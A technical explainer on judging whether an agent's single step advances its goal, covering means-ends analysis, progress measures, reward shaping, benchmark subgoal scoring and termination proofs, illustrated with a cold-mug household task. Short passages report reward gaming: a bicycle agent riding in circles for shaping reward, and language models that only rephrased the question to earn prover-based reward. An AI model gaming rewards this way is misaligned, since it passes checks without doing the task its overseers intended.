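# Judging whether an agent's step advances its goal, without a full planner

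## What it means to judge an agent one step at a time

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Chess programs, household robots, and language models that issue commands to a computer are all agents. A step test is a rule that accepts or rejects a single action based on whether it advances the agent's goal. Computer scientists have worked with such rules since the 1950s, at first to limit the number of possibilities a program had to consider. The rules matter again now that language-model agents act for long stretches without a person approving each command. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether an action advances the goal, because an agent that has not worked out its whole route often cannot tell which of its available actions lies on that route.

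### States, actions, goals and a cold mug

*Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (Li and Kingsford, 2026) defines a task in the standard way for planning research, as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a starting state and a goal. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment. The transition function T takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state, T(s, a). T(s, a) is undefined when the action is impossible, as when the agent tries to heat a mug from across the room. The goal is a test g on states, with g(s) = 1 if the goal holds in s and g(s) = 0 otherwise. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible in the state where it is taken, that ends in a state where the goal holds.

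A planner is a procedure that works out a sequence of actions from the present state to the goal. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. A policy need not come from a planner; for example, a habit is a policy, and so is a trained network that reacts to whatever it observes. A step test does less than either, since it only takes a state and one proposed action and returns "accept" or "reject".

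The goal test g is little help here because it returns 0 both for a state one action short of success and for a state from which success is impossible. Any grading of the states in between has to come from another source.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent operates by text commands. In an example adapted from that paper, an agent stands at a table holding a cold mug, and its goal is a heated mug on that table. The shortest route takes four actions: go to the microwave, heat the mug, return, and place it on the table. (In the simulator, opening the microwave can be a separate command, which this example omits.) If the agent instead puts the mug down right away, it satisfies half of the goal, but it must then pick the mug up again before taking the same four actions. A state's true distance is the smallest number of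 actions needed to reach the goal from it, so putting the mug down raises the true distance from four to five.

| Situation | Goal conditions met (hot; on the table) | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start: at the table, cold mug in hand | 0 of 2 | 4 |
| After going to the microwave | 0 of 2 | 3 |
| After heating | 1 of 2 | 2 |
| After returning | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| After placing the hot mug | 2 of 2 | 0 |
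| Instead, after placing the cold mug at the start | 1 of 2 | 5 |

Real systems fall into this trap. Liu and colleagues collected 116 states in which one action would satisfy the easy part of the goal, but another part had to be done first. They tested each state on JEV, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to the easy part and 14.6% to actions toward the part that had to come first. When the researchers deleted only the easy part from the goal, the second figure rose to 77.6%. So the model could identify the right action, but the easy part drew probability away from it.

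### Why anyone would want such a test

An agent could instead plan the whole route and follow it, but the search grows exponentially with the length of the route. In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) gave the size as B^D for a search to depth D in which every situation offers B continuations. With ten possible actions and a route of twenty steps, that is 10^20 sequences. An agent that judges only its next action considers ten candidates at each of the twenty steps, or two hundred in all. Newell and Simon thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. Later machines overturned that judgement, but faster hardware doesn't change the exponent. In some tasks the agent cannot even list its options, as in the liquid mixing that Li and Kingsford studied, where the volume to pour can be any number in a range.

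An agent also has to plan more than once. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, pointed out that a move on a real chessboard differs from a move in analysis because the player cannot take it back, and because its consequences often differ from the expected ones. Each surprise calls for fresh calculation. Simon also noted that "best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but in practice a program substitutes the move that scores highest on some approximate measure. This is already a kind of step test, and any flaws in the measure carry over to it.

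A second reason to judge individual steps is that it could make supervision easier, by warning of a failure earlier and more precisely. An agent with neither a plan nor a check may act aimlessly or pursue something other than its assigned goal. A test of the final outcome reveals the failure only after the attempt is over, and it doesn't identify which actions were responsible. Liu and colleagues note a similar problem in training, where a reward for the outcome gives every action in an attempt the same credit, including an action that changed nothing.

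### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the first program organised around this idea, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which appeared about 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is an early account of it. GPS used means-ends analysis, in which it found a difference between the present state and the goal, then chose an action to reduce that difference.

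Before GPS could start, somebody had to supply it with a good deal. Simon listed five items:

1. a description of the goal, or a test for it
2. a set of terms for describing states
3. a set of operators (actions), with the conditions under which each one applies
4. a set of differences, with a way to detect each
5. a "table of connections" that links every difference to the operators that can reduce it

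The last two items, which a person wrote, fully determined what GPS counted as progress.

*Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (Shrager, Pitman and Golec, 2026) reprints Simon's 1963 summary of the loop. The program compares the present object with the desired one, picks out a difference, and looks up an operator relevant to that difference. If the operator applies, the program applies it. If not, the program sets itself an intermediate goal of reaching a situation in which the operator would apply. Then it takes the result as the new present object and starts again.

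Newell and Simon illustrate the method with school algebra, where the task is to turn AX + B = CX + D into the form X = some number. The procedure subtracts the unwanted CX from both sides, which leaves (A − C)X + B = D. It then subtracts the unwanted B and divides by the remaining coefficient, A − C. A step test works perfectly here because each action removes one visible difference, no action brings an earlier difference back, and the procedure never has to choose between branches. Newell and Simon admit that this makes the example unusual.

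The mug is harder. It is cold and not on the table, so the starting state differs from the goal in two ways. If the program addresses the temperature first, the relevant operator is "heat", which applies only at the microwave, so the program goes there as an intermediate goal. The trip reduces neither of the original differences, but it makes heating possible. Means-ends analysis allows for such intermediate goals, while a bare rule of "always reduce the difference" does not. If the program addresses the location first, "place" is relevant and applies immediately, so the cold mug goes on the table. The loop as stated does not settle which difference comes first. A designer could rank the differences and have the program address the largest first, as Simon did in part of a later program, but a person then has to get the ranking right too.

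Because GPS worked on symbols, a bad choice wasted computing time but didn't have the real-world consequences it would have for an agent that acts as it goes, such as one in a kitchen. GPS combined means-ends analysis with a form of depth-first search, which follows one branch down and can back up to try another. In the vocabulary above, it was a planner that used a step test to decide where to look.

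Li and Kingsford recently revived the method as a prompt for language models. At each step, the prompt has the model list the unmet parts of the goal, propose an action that would reduce one of them, and treat any missing condition or quantity as a subgoal before committing to the action. On 189 liquid-mixing problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning solved 77.8% when given an ordinary prompt to reason step by step and 94.5% with the means-ends prompt. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 74.3% to 78.5%, and did equally well with a rival prompt based on search. The means-ends prompt also used about two to four times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt. When Li and Kingsford removed the instruction to recompute the contents of every vessel after every pour, Claude's score fell by 4.0 points, slightly more than when they removed the instructions on subgoals. Comparing the state with the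 goal evidently helps only to the extent that the agent tracks the state correctly.

A lighter version, called ReflAct, has an agent write one sentence on how its present state relates to the goal before it chooses each action. The prompt, reproduced in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), has no step for rejecting an action.

### The two errors

A step test can make two kinds of error. A false rejection rejects a step the agent needs, and a false acceptance accepts a step that brings the goal no nearer. The crudest test that the table above allows accepts an action only if it raises the number of goal conditions met. At the start, this test falsely rejects the trip to the microwave, because the count stays at zero, and falsely accepts putting down the cold mug, because the count rises to one. After that, the agent can never finish the four-action task, because the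 test rejects both picking the mug up again, which would lower the count, and walking to the microwave empty-handed, which would leave it unchanged.

False rejections like this are not rare. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) sorts the commands of a hand-written expert program for the same simulated household. Some commands change a fact that the goal mentions, such as heating the object or putting it in its destination. Others only go to, or open, something that a later step needs. The shortest plan for the mug includes two steps of this second kind, going to the microwave and returning to the table, so a test that required every step to change a goal fact would reject half of the best possible plan. Whether a test can accept such steps depends on how it defines progress, and there are several competing definitions.

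False acceptances are harder to see because each accepted step may be correct by itself. In one failed run that Li and Kingsford examined, a model mixing three liquids reached exactly the required four litres, but the second liquid made up 40.0% of the mixture instead of the required 26.67%. The model had handled one pour at a time, and because the source vessels held mixtures, topping up one ingredient added too much of another.

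The two errors also have different consequences. Accepting the cold placement adds two actions, for a total of six instead of four, if the agent makes no further mistakes. In a less forgiving task, the accepted step might be irreversible. A false rejection does no harm if the agent has another good action to take, but if it has none, it can't reach its goal. Loosening a test makes it less likely to reject a needed step but more likely to accept a useless one.

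What the agent does after a rejection therefore matters a great deal. Shrager and colleagues got Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961 running again, a program that applied the methods of GPS to writing computer code. After each attempt, it checked whether the routine it was building had improved, and gave up if it saw no improvement. One routine, which Simon had published as a success, failed in the revived program. The routine came with two kinds of description, and the program always tried the first, made no progress, and stopped without looking at the second. When the researchers deleted the first description, the program produced exactly the published code. The check had correctly found that the first attempt achieved nothing, but the program had no way to try something else afterward.

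### Before the action or after it

A test can judge a step before or after the agent takes it. A test beforehand, called a gate, can stop a proposed action and prevent harm, but it requires predicting what the action will lead to. A test afterwards, called an audit, uses the record, which shows some of those consequences. Because the action has already happened, an audit can only lead to a response, such as halting the agent, ordering a repair, or using the verdict in later training.

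Liu and colleagues measured the difference with a single judge. They had JEV score actions in recorded attempts by whether each had helped achieve the goal. JEV first saw only the record up to and including the action, as a gate would, and then the whole record with the outcome labels hidden. One attempt was much like the mug example, with a cabinet in place of the table. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, went to the microwave, opened it, heated the mug and put it back. With only the partial record, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, going to the microwave 0.23 and opening it 0.20. A gate that allowed only actions scoring above 0.5 would have made both errors within three commands, allowing the premature placement and blocking the move to the microwave.

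When JEV was given the whole record, its score for opening the microwave rose to 0.76 and its score for going there rose to 0.50, while its score for the premature placement fell to 0.60. That is a large improvement, though the wasted placement still scored higher than the necessary trip. An audit held too early can even do worse than a gate. When JEV was given only the immediate result of each action, its score for the premature placement rose to 0.90, because the mug was now in the cabinet. The scores for the microwave steps recovered only as the record grew to include the heating those steps made possible.

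## Choosing a definition of progress

Liu and colleagues asked JEV whether an action had helped without defining "helped". The designer of a step test has to define it in advance. Planning research and reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) offer at least four candidate definitions. In each, s is the current state, a is the proposed action, and s′ = T(s, a) is the next state.

1. More goal conditions satisfied: accept a if c(s′) > c(s), where c(s) is the number of goal conditions that hold in s.
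2. Lower true distance: accept a if d(s′) < d(s), where d(s) is the smallest number of actions that leads from s to the goal.
3. No loss of value: accept a if A(s, a) ≥ 0, where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action.
4. Higher chance of success: accept a if P(s′) > P(s), where P(s) is the probability that a named policy, taking over in s, reaches the goal.

### What speaks for each

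Counting conditions takes the least work, because it needs only the goal and a reading of two states. It requires no prediction beyond the next state, and two people who apply it will normally agree. It is safest when the conditions don't interfere with one another. If the goal is two pencils in a drawer, placing each pencil is progress that the agent never has to undo. Liu and colleagues found a similar divide when they let JEV choose the actions itself. JEV completed 70.8% of the household tasks with two objects to place in either order, but only 14.7% of those in which it had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it.

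True distance is closest to what people ordinarily mean by getting nearer. Unlike the condition count, it can give credit for a trip to the microwave. But computing it requires finding the shortest route, which is the work the step test was meant to avoid. It also requires exact knowledge of what actions do. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) describes an odd rule in the simulated household *ALFWorld* that lets an agent heat an object while holding it, even if the microwave is closed. The mug task therefore takes four actions. An agent that reasoned from a real kitchen would also count opening the door, putting the mug in and taking it out, for a total of seven.

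Value can account for chance and for actions with different penalties, which a count of actions ignores. V(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the agent follows a given policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. Both usually multiply each reward by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that early success is worth more than late success. If the result of the action is certain, Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′), where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Otherwise, Q(s, a) is the average of r + γV(s′) over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

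Suppose the table in the mug example also holds a faulty heater, which heats the mug half the time and shatters it otherwise, and there is no other mug. The shortest route that could work now takes two actions, heating the mug on the spot and putting it down. A test based on true distance would favour the heater and reject the trip to the microwave. With a reward of 1 for finishing and a discount of 0.9, using the heater is worth 0.45 and going to the microwave is worth 0.729, so a test based on value would favour the microwave.

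A practical advantage of the chance of success under a named policy is that it can be measured without a planner, by running the policy from the state many times and counting how often it reaches the goal. The policy has to be named because the chance of success depends on who acts from that state onward. An expert might win a chess position that a beginner would lose, so whether a step counts as progress can depend on which of them will play the remaining moves.

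### Three actions for the cold mug

At the start of the mug task, the agent could go to the microwave, place the cold mug on the table, or wait one step. The value column and the last column below both assume that the agent acts perfectly after this first action. The value column uses a reward of 1 for the action that completes the task and a discount of 0.9, while the last column uses no discount and no deadline.

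| Action | Conditions met afterwards (0 before) | True distance afterwards (4 before) | Advantage | Chance of success afterwards (1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the microwave | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Place the cold mug | 1 | 5 | −0.139 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 | −0.073 | 1 |

A state at distance d is worth 0.9^(d−1), so the starting state is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Going to the microwave leads to a state worth 0.81, or 0.729 after one step of delay, so its advantage is 0. Placing the cold mug leads to a state worth 0.656, or 0.590 after the delay, so its advantage is −0.139. Waiting leaves the agent in a state worth 0.729, or 0.656 after the delay, so its advantage is −0.073.

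The condition count accepts only the cold placement, the worst of the three. True distance and advantage both accept only the trip. These two tests accept exactly the same actions in every task where each action has a certain result and the only reward is for reaching the goal. In such a task, the advantage is γ^d(s′) − γ^(d(s)−1), which is zero if the distance fell by one and negative otherwise. The advantage also shows how bad each mistake is.

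The chance of success is the same after all three actions, because a perfect agent with unlimited time can pick the mug up again, or stop waiting, and still finish. If a step had to raise that chance to count as progress, all three would fail, including the right one, and if it only had to avoid lowering the chance, all three would pass, even waiting forever. A tight deadline would change this. With exactly four actions left, the chance stays at 1 after the trip and falls to 0 after either of the others.

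### The best action loses nothing

The right action scores zero because, under perfect continuation, no action can score higher. The value of a state already assumes that the agent will take the best available action, so V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a). The best action therefore has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that carries out a perfect plan never shows a gain on this measure. It "advances" only in the sense that it loses none of its position's value.

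This is why the third formula has "at least zero" where the others have "more than". A designer who required a positive advantage would stop the agent entirely. But even "at least zero" accepts only optimal actions, and identifying those is as hard as solving the task. A designer could instead tolerate small losses. In the mug example, a tolerance of 0.1 would allow waiting and still reject the cold placement. The designer could also compare each action with doing nothing, in which case the trip scores +0.073.

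### Judging by a weaker way of continuing

Good steps do show a gain if the policy that takes over is fallible. Suppose it takes the right action with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise ruins the task beyond repair. From distance d it succeeds with probability 0.8^d, which is 0.410 at the start. This probability is 0.512 after the trip to the microwave, 0.328 after the cold placement, and still 0.410 after waiting. The trip therefore passes the test, and the other two steps fail. The trip counts as a gain because the policy no longer has to take that step, which it might have got wrong.

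Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built a training method on this idea for language models that solve mathematics problems. A state was the problem plus the lines written so far, and an action was the next line. They scored each line by how much it changed the chance that a separate policy, which they called the prover, would reach a correct answer by continuing from there. This change is the line's advantage under the prover.

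The researchers insisted on measuring progress by the change in the chance of success because its level also depends on how good the position was before the line. In their example, a search procedure has two partial solutions and room to keep only some of the continuations. One partial solution is promising, but the next line lowers its chance of success by 0.05. The other is less promising, but the next line raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by the level keeps the harmful line and drops the helpful one. The level also worked badly as a training reward. When the researchers rewarded lines by a strong prover's chance of success, the resulting models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so restating it earned a high reward.

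A strong prover is also a poor measure of change. It succeeds from almost anywhere, so every line scores about zero, just as perfect continuation gave three identical entries in the last column of the table. A very weak prover fails from almost anywhere, so its scores are also about zero. The useful range lies between the two. A policy that succeeds with probability p on each attempt, given K attempts and a perfect check on the answers, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a line raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain is 0.10 with one attempt, 0.25 with four, and only 0.03 with 32, because success was nearly certain already.

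The experiments fit this. With a model of two billion parameters, provers that had four attempts guided the search better than provers that had two or 32. With a model of 27 billion parameters, a weaker nine-billion-parameter prover did better than the model itself. According to Setlur and colleagues' analysis, a weak prover must also rank actions similarly enough to the model in training, or its guidance will conflict with what that model can use.

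They argue against using the agent's own policy as the prover because, in training, this adds nothing to an ordinary reward for correct answers. That problem doesn't arise in a step test, so it is reasonable to measure whether a step raised the agent's own chances of success. But if the agent nearly always fails, every measured change will be close to zero.

### Credit that an agent cannot collect by going in circles

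A designer who trains an agent often adds a small reward for each step of apparent progress, because a reward that comes only at the end gives the agent little to learn from. This is called reward shaping, and it lets the agent exploit the definition of progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and gave no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned a reward on part of each circle and lost nothing on the rest.

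The same rule would fail on the mug task. If the agent earns 1 whenever it satisfies a goal condition and loses nothing for undoing one, it can earn 10 by putting the cold mug in place ten times, picking it up in between, even though the mug is still cold at the end.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy in 1999. The designer gives each state a score Φ(s), called a potential, and sets the extra reward for a step to

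F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without a discount (γ = 1), this is the change in the score. The changes around any loop sum to zero, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, and the loop ends at the score where it began. If Φ counts satisfied goal conditions, placing the cold mug earns 1 and picking it up again loses 1. Every route from the start to the goal earns the same total, Φ(goal) − Φ(start), by the same cancellation, so the extra reward cannot make a bad route look better than a good one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, with or without a discount, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every possible set of transition rules.

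The theorem's guarantee applies to a learner that adds up rewards over its whole future, not to a gate that checks one reward at a time. With the condition count as the potential, placing the cold mug earns +1 immediately, and the matching −1 comes only when the agent picks the mug up again. A gate that accepts every step with positive credit would still accept this mistake.

Discounting can also make waiting look like progress. If Φ is minus the true distance to the goal and γ is 0.9, an agent that waits at distance 4 receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−4) − (−4) = +0.4. This is harmless for the learner because the theorem still holds, but a gate that counts any positive value as progress would let the agent wait indefinitely. With this kind of potential, a step test should use the undiscounted change in Φ.

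If the potential Φ(s) is the true value V(s) under perfect continuation, the ordinary reward plus the extra reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the advantage. The best action then earns exactly zero at each step, and any mistake immediately earns a negative reward. The course notes *Reward Shaping* state that with this potential, the reshaped task as a whole has a value of zero from every state. This potential is ideal for both a gate and a learner, but writing it down requires having already solved the task.

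### The share of subgoals achieved

Current evaluations of language-model agents often use a measure similar to the condition count. Someone divides the task into subgoals, and the score is the fraction achieved. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) popularised this practice. For the task of cleaning an egg and putting it in the microwave, for example, its subgoals are opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. The score therefore includes preparatory steps that a count of the final conditions would leave out. Four people rated the progress in 60 recorded attempts on each of eight kinds of task, and their average ratings correlated with the automatic score at above 0.95 for every kind.

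The argument for partial credit is that a success rate alone discards a lot of information. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. On the 30 tasks that required reproducing a program's behaviour from examples, the average score was 0.221 when only complete success counted and 0.653 with partial credit. The gap persists among the best models. In 2024, GPT-4 averaged 70.0% progress and 47.9% success in Ma and colleagues' tests. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.69 in partial credit on Li and colleagues' much harder tasks and solved 48.1% of them, counting scores of at least 0.95 as solved.

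Ma and colleagues report the highest share reached so far, so their score never falls. An agent therefore can't gain credit by repeating an old achievement, but the score also doesn't show when it loses progress. Li and colleagues scored the work as it stood every 30 minutes and found 65 runs that finished more than 0.05 below their score at the 30- or 60-minute mark, a decline that a running maximum would not have shown. Most of these runs were games and puzzles, where a later move can spoil a good position.

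*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes, in a score that rewards early progress, that an agent cannot undo a completed milestone. The assumption suits milestones that stay true, such as having called a certain tool, but it would be badly wrong for the mug. An agent that places the cold mug on the table, picks it up, takes it to the microwave and heats it has achieved both "on the table" and "hot" at some point, so it would score 100% with the hot mug still in its hand.

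Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, avoid this by keeping two numbers. If a task has m subgoals, current progress after step t is

P(t) = (number of subgoals that hold after step t) / m,

and it falls when the agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves a correct page. They record the highest value so far separately. For a step test, current progress is the one to use, because the agent has to continue from where it is now.

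A share of completed subgoals can also fail to reflect the order in which they must happen. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, addresses this by counting only the subproblems solved before the first failure. A model that solves the first, second and fourth of four gets credit for two. The same rule gives no credit for the cold placement if heating must come first. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar chain for household tasks (locate the object, pick it up, treat it, place it) and marks the placement as an error again if the agent later removes the object. These rules prevent the false acceptance of the cold placement, but they do less to prevent the false rejection of the trip to the microwave, because the chain has no entry for reaching it and movement that completes no subgoal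 earns nothing.

The share also depends on how someone divided the task. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that act in simulated physical environments, splits an interrupted errand into the parts before and after the interruption, so one errand contributes two subgoals. Such choices matter when all subgoals have equal weight. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) weights each subtask by how critical it is, which is more sensible in principle but requires a person to choose the weights.

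Weighting the subgoals cannot turn the share completed into a measure of distance from the goal, because placing the cold mug increases both the share and the distance. Gan and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts at website tasks in which GPT-5.5 had used up its 25 actions. On average, the attempts peaked at 56.2% of subgoals completed. Eight reached at least 80%, but none reached 100%. The share alone doesn't show whether one of those eight was a single click from success or had reached a dead end.

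## Checking that approved steps add up to reaching the goal

A step test that compares a progress measure before and after each action can fail in two ways. It can approve a step into a dead end, from which the agent can't reach the goal. It can also leave the agent in a local minimum, a state short of the goal where no available action improves the measure. Planning researchers have worked out which measures prevent both failures, so that an agent that keeps taking approved steps is certain to reach the goal. Below, h(s) is the measure at state s, and lower values mean closer to the goal. The test accepts an action leading from s to s′ only if h(s′) < h(s).

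### Two conditions on the measure

Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains*, call a state alive if the agent can reach it from the start, can still reach the goal from it, and is not at the goal yet. A successor is any state one action away. They set two conditions:

- Descending: every alive state has at least one successor with a lower value of h.
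- Dead-end avoiding: whenever a successor of an alive state has a lower value of h, the agent can still reach the goal from that successor.

The restriction to alive states is necessary. If every non-goal state in a finite task had a successor with a lower value, an agent could reach the goal from any state by repeatedly moving to such a successor. No measure could therefore meet the unrestricted condition in a task with dead ends, since the goal can't be reached from them.

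In the mug task, the number of unmet goal conditions is not a descending measure. Once the agent has put the cold mug on the table, no single action lowers the count, although the agent could still finish. The count can also fail to avoid dead ends. If the mug had to end up hot in a cabinet that locks as soon as something goes in, putting the cold mug inside would lower the count from 2 to 1, but the agent could never finish.

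Giving the conditions different weights doesn't help. Seipp and colleagues study measures that add up a fixed weight for each fact that holds in a state, such as "the agent is at the table" or "the mug is hot". Walking to the microwave replaces one location fact with another, so it changes the sum by the same amount each time, and walking back changes it by the opposite amount. The agent needs both trips, but at most one of them can lower the sum. For both to lower the measure, it must also include a weight for at least one combination of facts, such as being at the microwave with a cold mug. Seipp and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks in which an action and its exact reverse are both needed at some point.

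### Why the agent must arrive

Suppose the measure meets both conditions, the task has finitely many states, and the agent can reach the goal from the start. The agent repeatedly takes any action that lowers h until it reaches the goal or finds no such action.

The agent never enters a dead end, because it starts in a state from which it can reach the goal, and dead-end avoidance preserves this with each accepted step. It also never gets stuck before the goal. Every state it visits is reachable from the start, and the agent can still reach the goal from there, so the state is either the goal or alive, and an alive state has a successor with lower h. Finally, the agent can't continue forever, because h falls with every step, so it never visits the same state twice, and there are finitely many states. It must therefore stop, and it can stop only at the goal.

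If h is always a whole number, each step lowers it by at least 1, so the agent reaches the goal within h(start) − h(min) steps, where h(min) is the lowest value of any state. If h is the true distance, the mug task takes at most 4 − 0 = 4 steps.

The proof doesn't guarantee a short route, because the starting value can be very large. For example, an agent might have to take a row of 20 switches from all off to all on by counting up in binary, one number per action. A simple weighted sum of the switches meets both conditions, and every action makes progress, but the agent needs 1,048,575 actions to finish.

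It also assumes that actions are deterministic and that the agent tries actions until one passes. A gate in front of a language model can only accept or reject the actions the model proposes, so if the model keeps proposing the same rejected command, the agent makes no progress even with a perfect measure.

How good the measure must be depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent always takes the action that lowers h most, a dead end may have a lower value than the current state, as long as it is never among the lowest successors. If a gate accepts any action that lowers h, no dead-end successor may have a lower value than the current state, because the agent might propose the action leading there first. In tasks where no single action can put the goal out of reach, most commonly because the agent can undo every action, dead-end avoidance holds automatically and only the descending condition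 needs checking.

### A weaker condition that still guarantees arrival

The descending condition covers every alive state, including many that an agent following the test would never enter. *Novelty vs. Potential Heuristics* (Dold and Helmert, 2024) replaced it with a condition on fewer states. The paper calls a state "wet" if the agent can reach it from the starting state by steps that each lower the measure, without first passing through the goal, just as water poured on the starting state would flow downhill. The condition amounts to requiring that every wet state short of the goal have a successor with a lower measure. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) calls a measure that meets this condition direct.

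The condition already prevents approved steps from leading into dead ends, so no separate rule is needed here. If an approved step did lead into one, the agent could never again reach a state from which the goal is reachable. It could only keep descending through the finitely many dead-end states until it reached one with no lower successor. That state would be wet, which the condition forbids.

A measure that meets both of the original conditions is always direct, since every wet state short of the goal is then alive. This small graph, adapted from an example by Pereira and colleagues, shows that the reverse is false. The value of h is in brackets, and the arrows mark possible actions.

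```
    a (3)
     ↑↓
  start (3)  →  b (2)  →  d (1)  →  goal (0)
```

State a is alive because the agent can step into it and still reach the goal by stepping back. But its only exit leads to the start, which has the same h value, so a has no lower successor and the measure is not descending. The measure is still direct. The step from the start to a doesn't lower h, so it fails the test, and the agent goes through b and d to the goal.

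The weaker condition does not guarantee recovery. If a person moves the agent into state a, or a misfired action puts it there, the test will reject the only way out. A descending, dead-end-avoiding measure would still lead the agent to the goal from any alive state. For an agent in a kitchen or on a live website, where surprises are normal, that is a good reason to prefer the stronger condition when it is feasible. Verifying either condition can take a great deal of computation.

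Pereira and colleagues tested how much directness matters. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a measure as a Python function for each of ten planning domains, checked each function on small training tasks, and returned any state where the condition failed for the model to repair the function. They then ran an agent that accepted improving steps on 900 mostly larger tasks. It solved an average of 623.3 tasks over three runs. The same one-step procedure solved 30 with FF, a standard planning measure not designed to be direct.

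Of the 2,700 test runs, only one stopped because no action improved the measure. The other failures, roughly 830, ran out of time. The condition therefore held almost everywhere the agents went, but the runs that timed out don't show whether it would have held for the rest of their routes.

One of the repairs shows how a reasonable measure can break the condition. Block 1 sits on block 2, block 3 sits on block 4, and the task is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The first measure, h, counted two actions for each misplaced block, so the start scored 4. Lifting either block removed one action from the count but added a penalty of 2, because the other block still covered the lifted block's destination. This raised h to 5, so the test would have rejected both useful moves. The repaired measure also applies the penalty at the start, where the two blocks are already in each other's way. The start now scores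 6 and lifting either block lowers h to 5, so the agent can proceed.

### When actions have uncertain results

If actions can fail, no measure will fall at every step, but it can still fall on average. Let h be zero at the goal and never negative. Kötzing and Krejca (2018), in *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift*, prove that if h falls by at least ε per step in expectation, whatever has happened so far, then

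expected number of steps to the goal ≤ h(start) / ε.

With a starting value of 4 and an average fall of 0.5, the agent arrives in at most 8 steps on average.

Over the first n steps, or fewer if the agent reaches the goal sooner, the measure starts at h(start) and falls by at least ε on average with each step taken. It can't go below zero, so the average total decrease is at most h(start), and the average number of steps taken is at most h(start)/ε. This limit is the same for every n, so it also applies to the average number of steps needed to reach the goal.

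Suppose each action takes the agent one unit closer to the goal with probability 0.75 and one unit further away with probability 0.25. The distance falls by 0.5 per step on average, so the expected number of steps from a distance of 4 is exactly 8. An audit that halted the agent the first time h rose would stop 68% of these attempts, although all of them would otherwise have reached the goal. When results are uncertain, the test has to be based on an action's average result, so that some bad individual results are allowed. The bound on the expected number of steps also helps in setting a time limit. If the average is at most 8, the chance of needing 80 steps or more is at most 10%, by Markov's inequality.

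The requirement that h never be negative is easy to overlook, but without it the average fall per step can give a misleading estimate of the time to reach the goal. Kötzing and Krejca give an example in which h starts at 1. With the example's parameter n set to 100, h stays at 1 with probability 0.99 at each step and otherwise jumps to −99. The average fall is 1 per step, which would suggest arrival after one step, but arrival actually takes 100 steps on average. The rare jump far past the target raises the average fall, so the ordinary steps look productive even though they achieve nothing.

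The theorem also can't apply when the agent risks permanent failure. If an action sometimes shatters the only mug, the measure would have to keep falling on average even afterwards, and the theorem would then imply that the agent still finishes, which is impossible. So no measure can satisfy the condition for such a task. If an agent always has some small chance of ruining its task, the bound applies at best to attempts in an idealised model that ignores that chance.

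Researchers in several fields have found this theorem independently. Lengler (2017) notes in *Drift Analysis* that it has many names, including the Lyapunov function method.

### Ranking functions in computer science

Programmers met the same problem when they tried to prove that a program stops. Alan Turing described a solution in 1949 in a talk that Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces. The programmer supplies a quantity that falls continually and vanishes when the machine stops, and a checker verifies the fall at each point of the program. Turing's example computed a factorial by repeated addition, with a short loop inside a longer one. The quantity was

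2^80 (n − r) + 2^40 (r − s) + k,

where n − r counts the remaining rounds of the outer loop, r − s tracks the inner loop, and k marks the position in the program. The inner count goes back up whenever a new outer round begins, but the outer count has so much more weight that the total still falls. Turing added that the quantity could also serve as an upper limit on the running time.

*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) generalized the method by letting the quantity take values in any well-ordered set, meaning a set with no infinite descending sequence. Whole numbers from zero up qualify. Positive fractions don't, because a sequence like 1, 1/2, 1/4 can fall forever, which is one way for an agent in an endless task to improve at every step and never reach its goal. Pairs of whole numbers also qualify if the first number takes priority, as in dictionary order. An agent that has to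 heat several mugs could use the pair (mugs left, actions left for the current mug). Finishing one mug raises the second number but lowers the first, so the step still counts as progress. Floyd stressed that this method proves a global property of a program "by local arguments", which is also what a step test needs to do.

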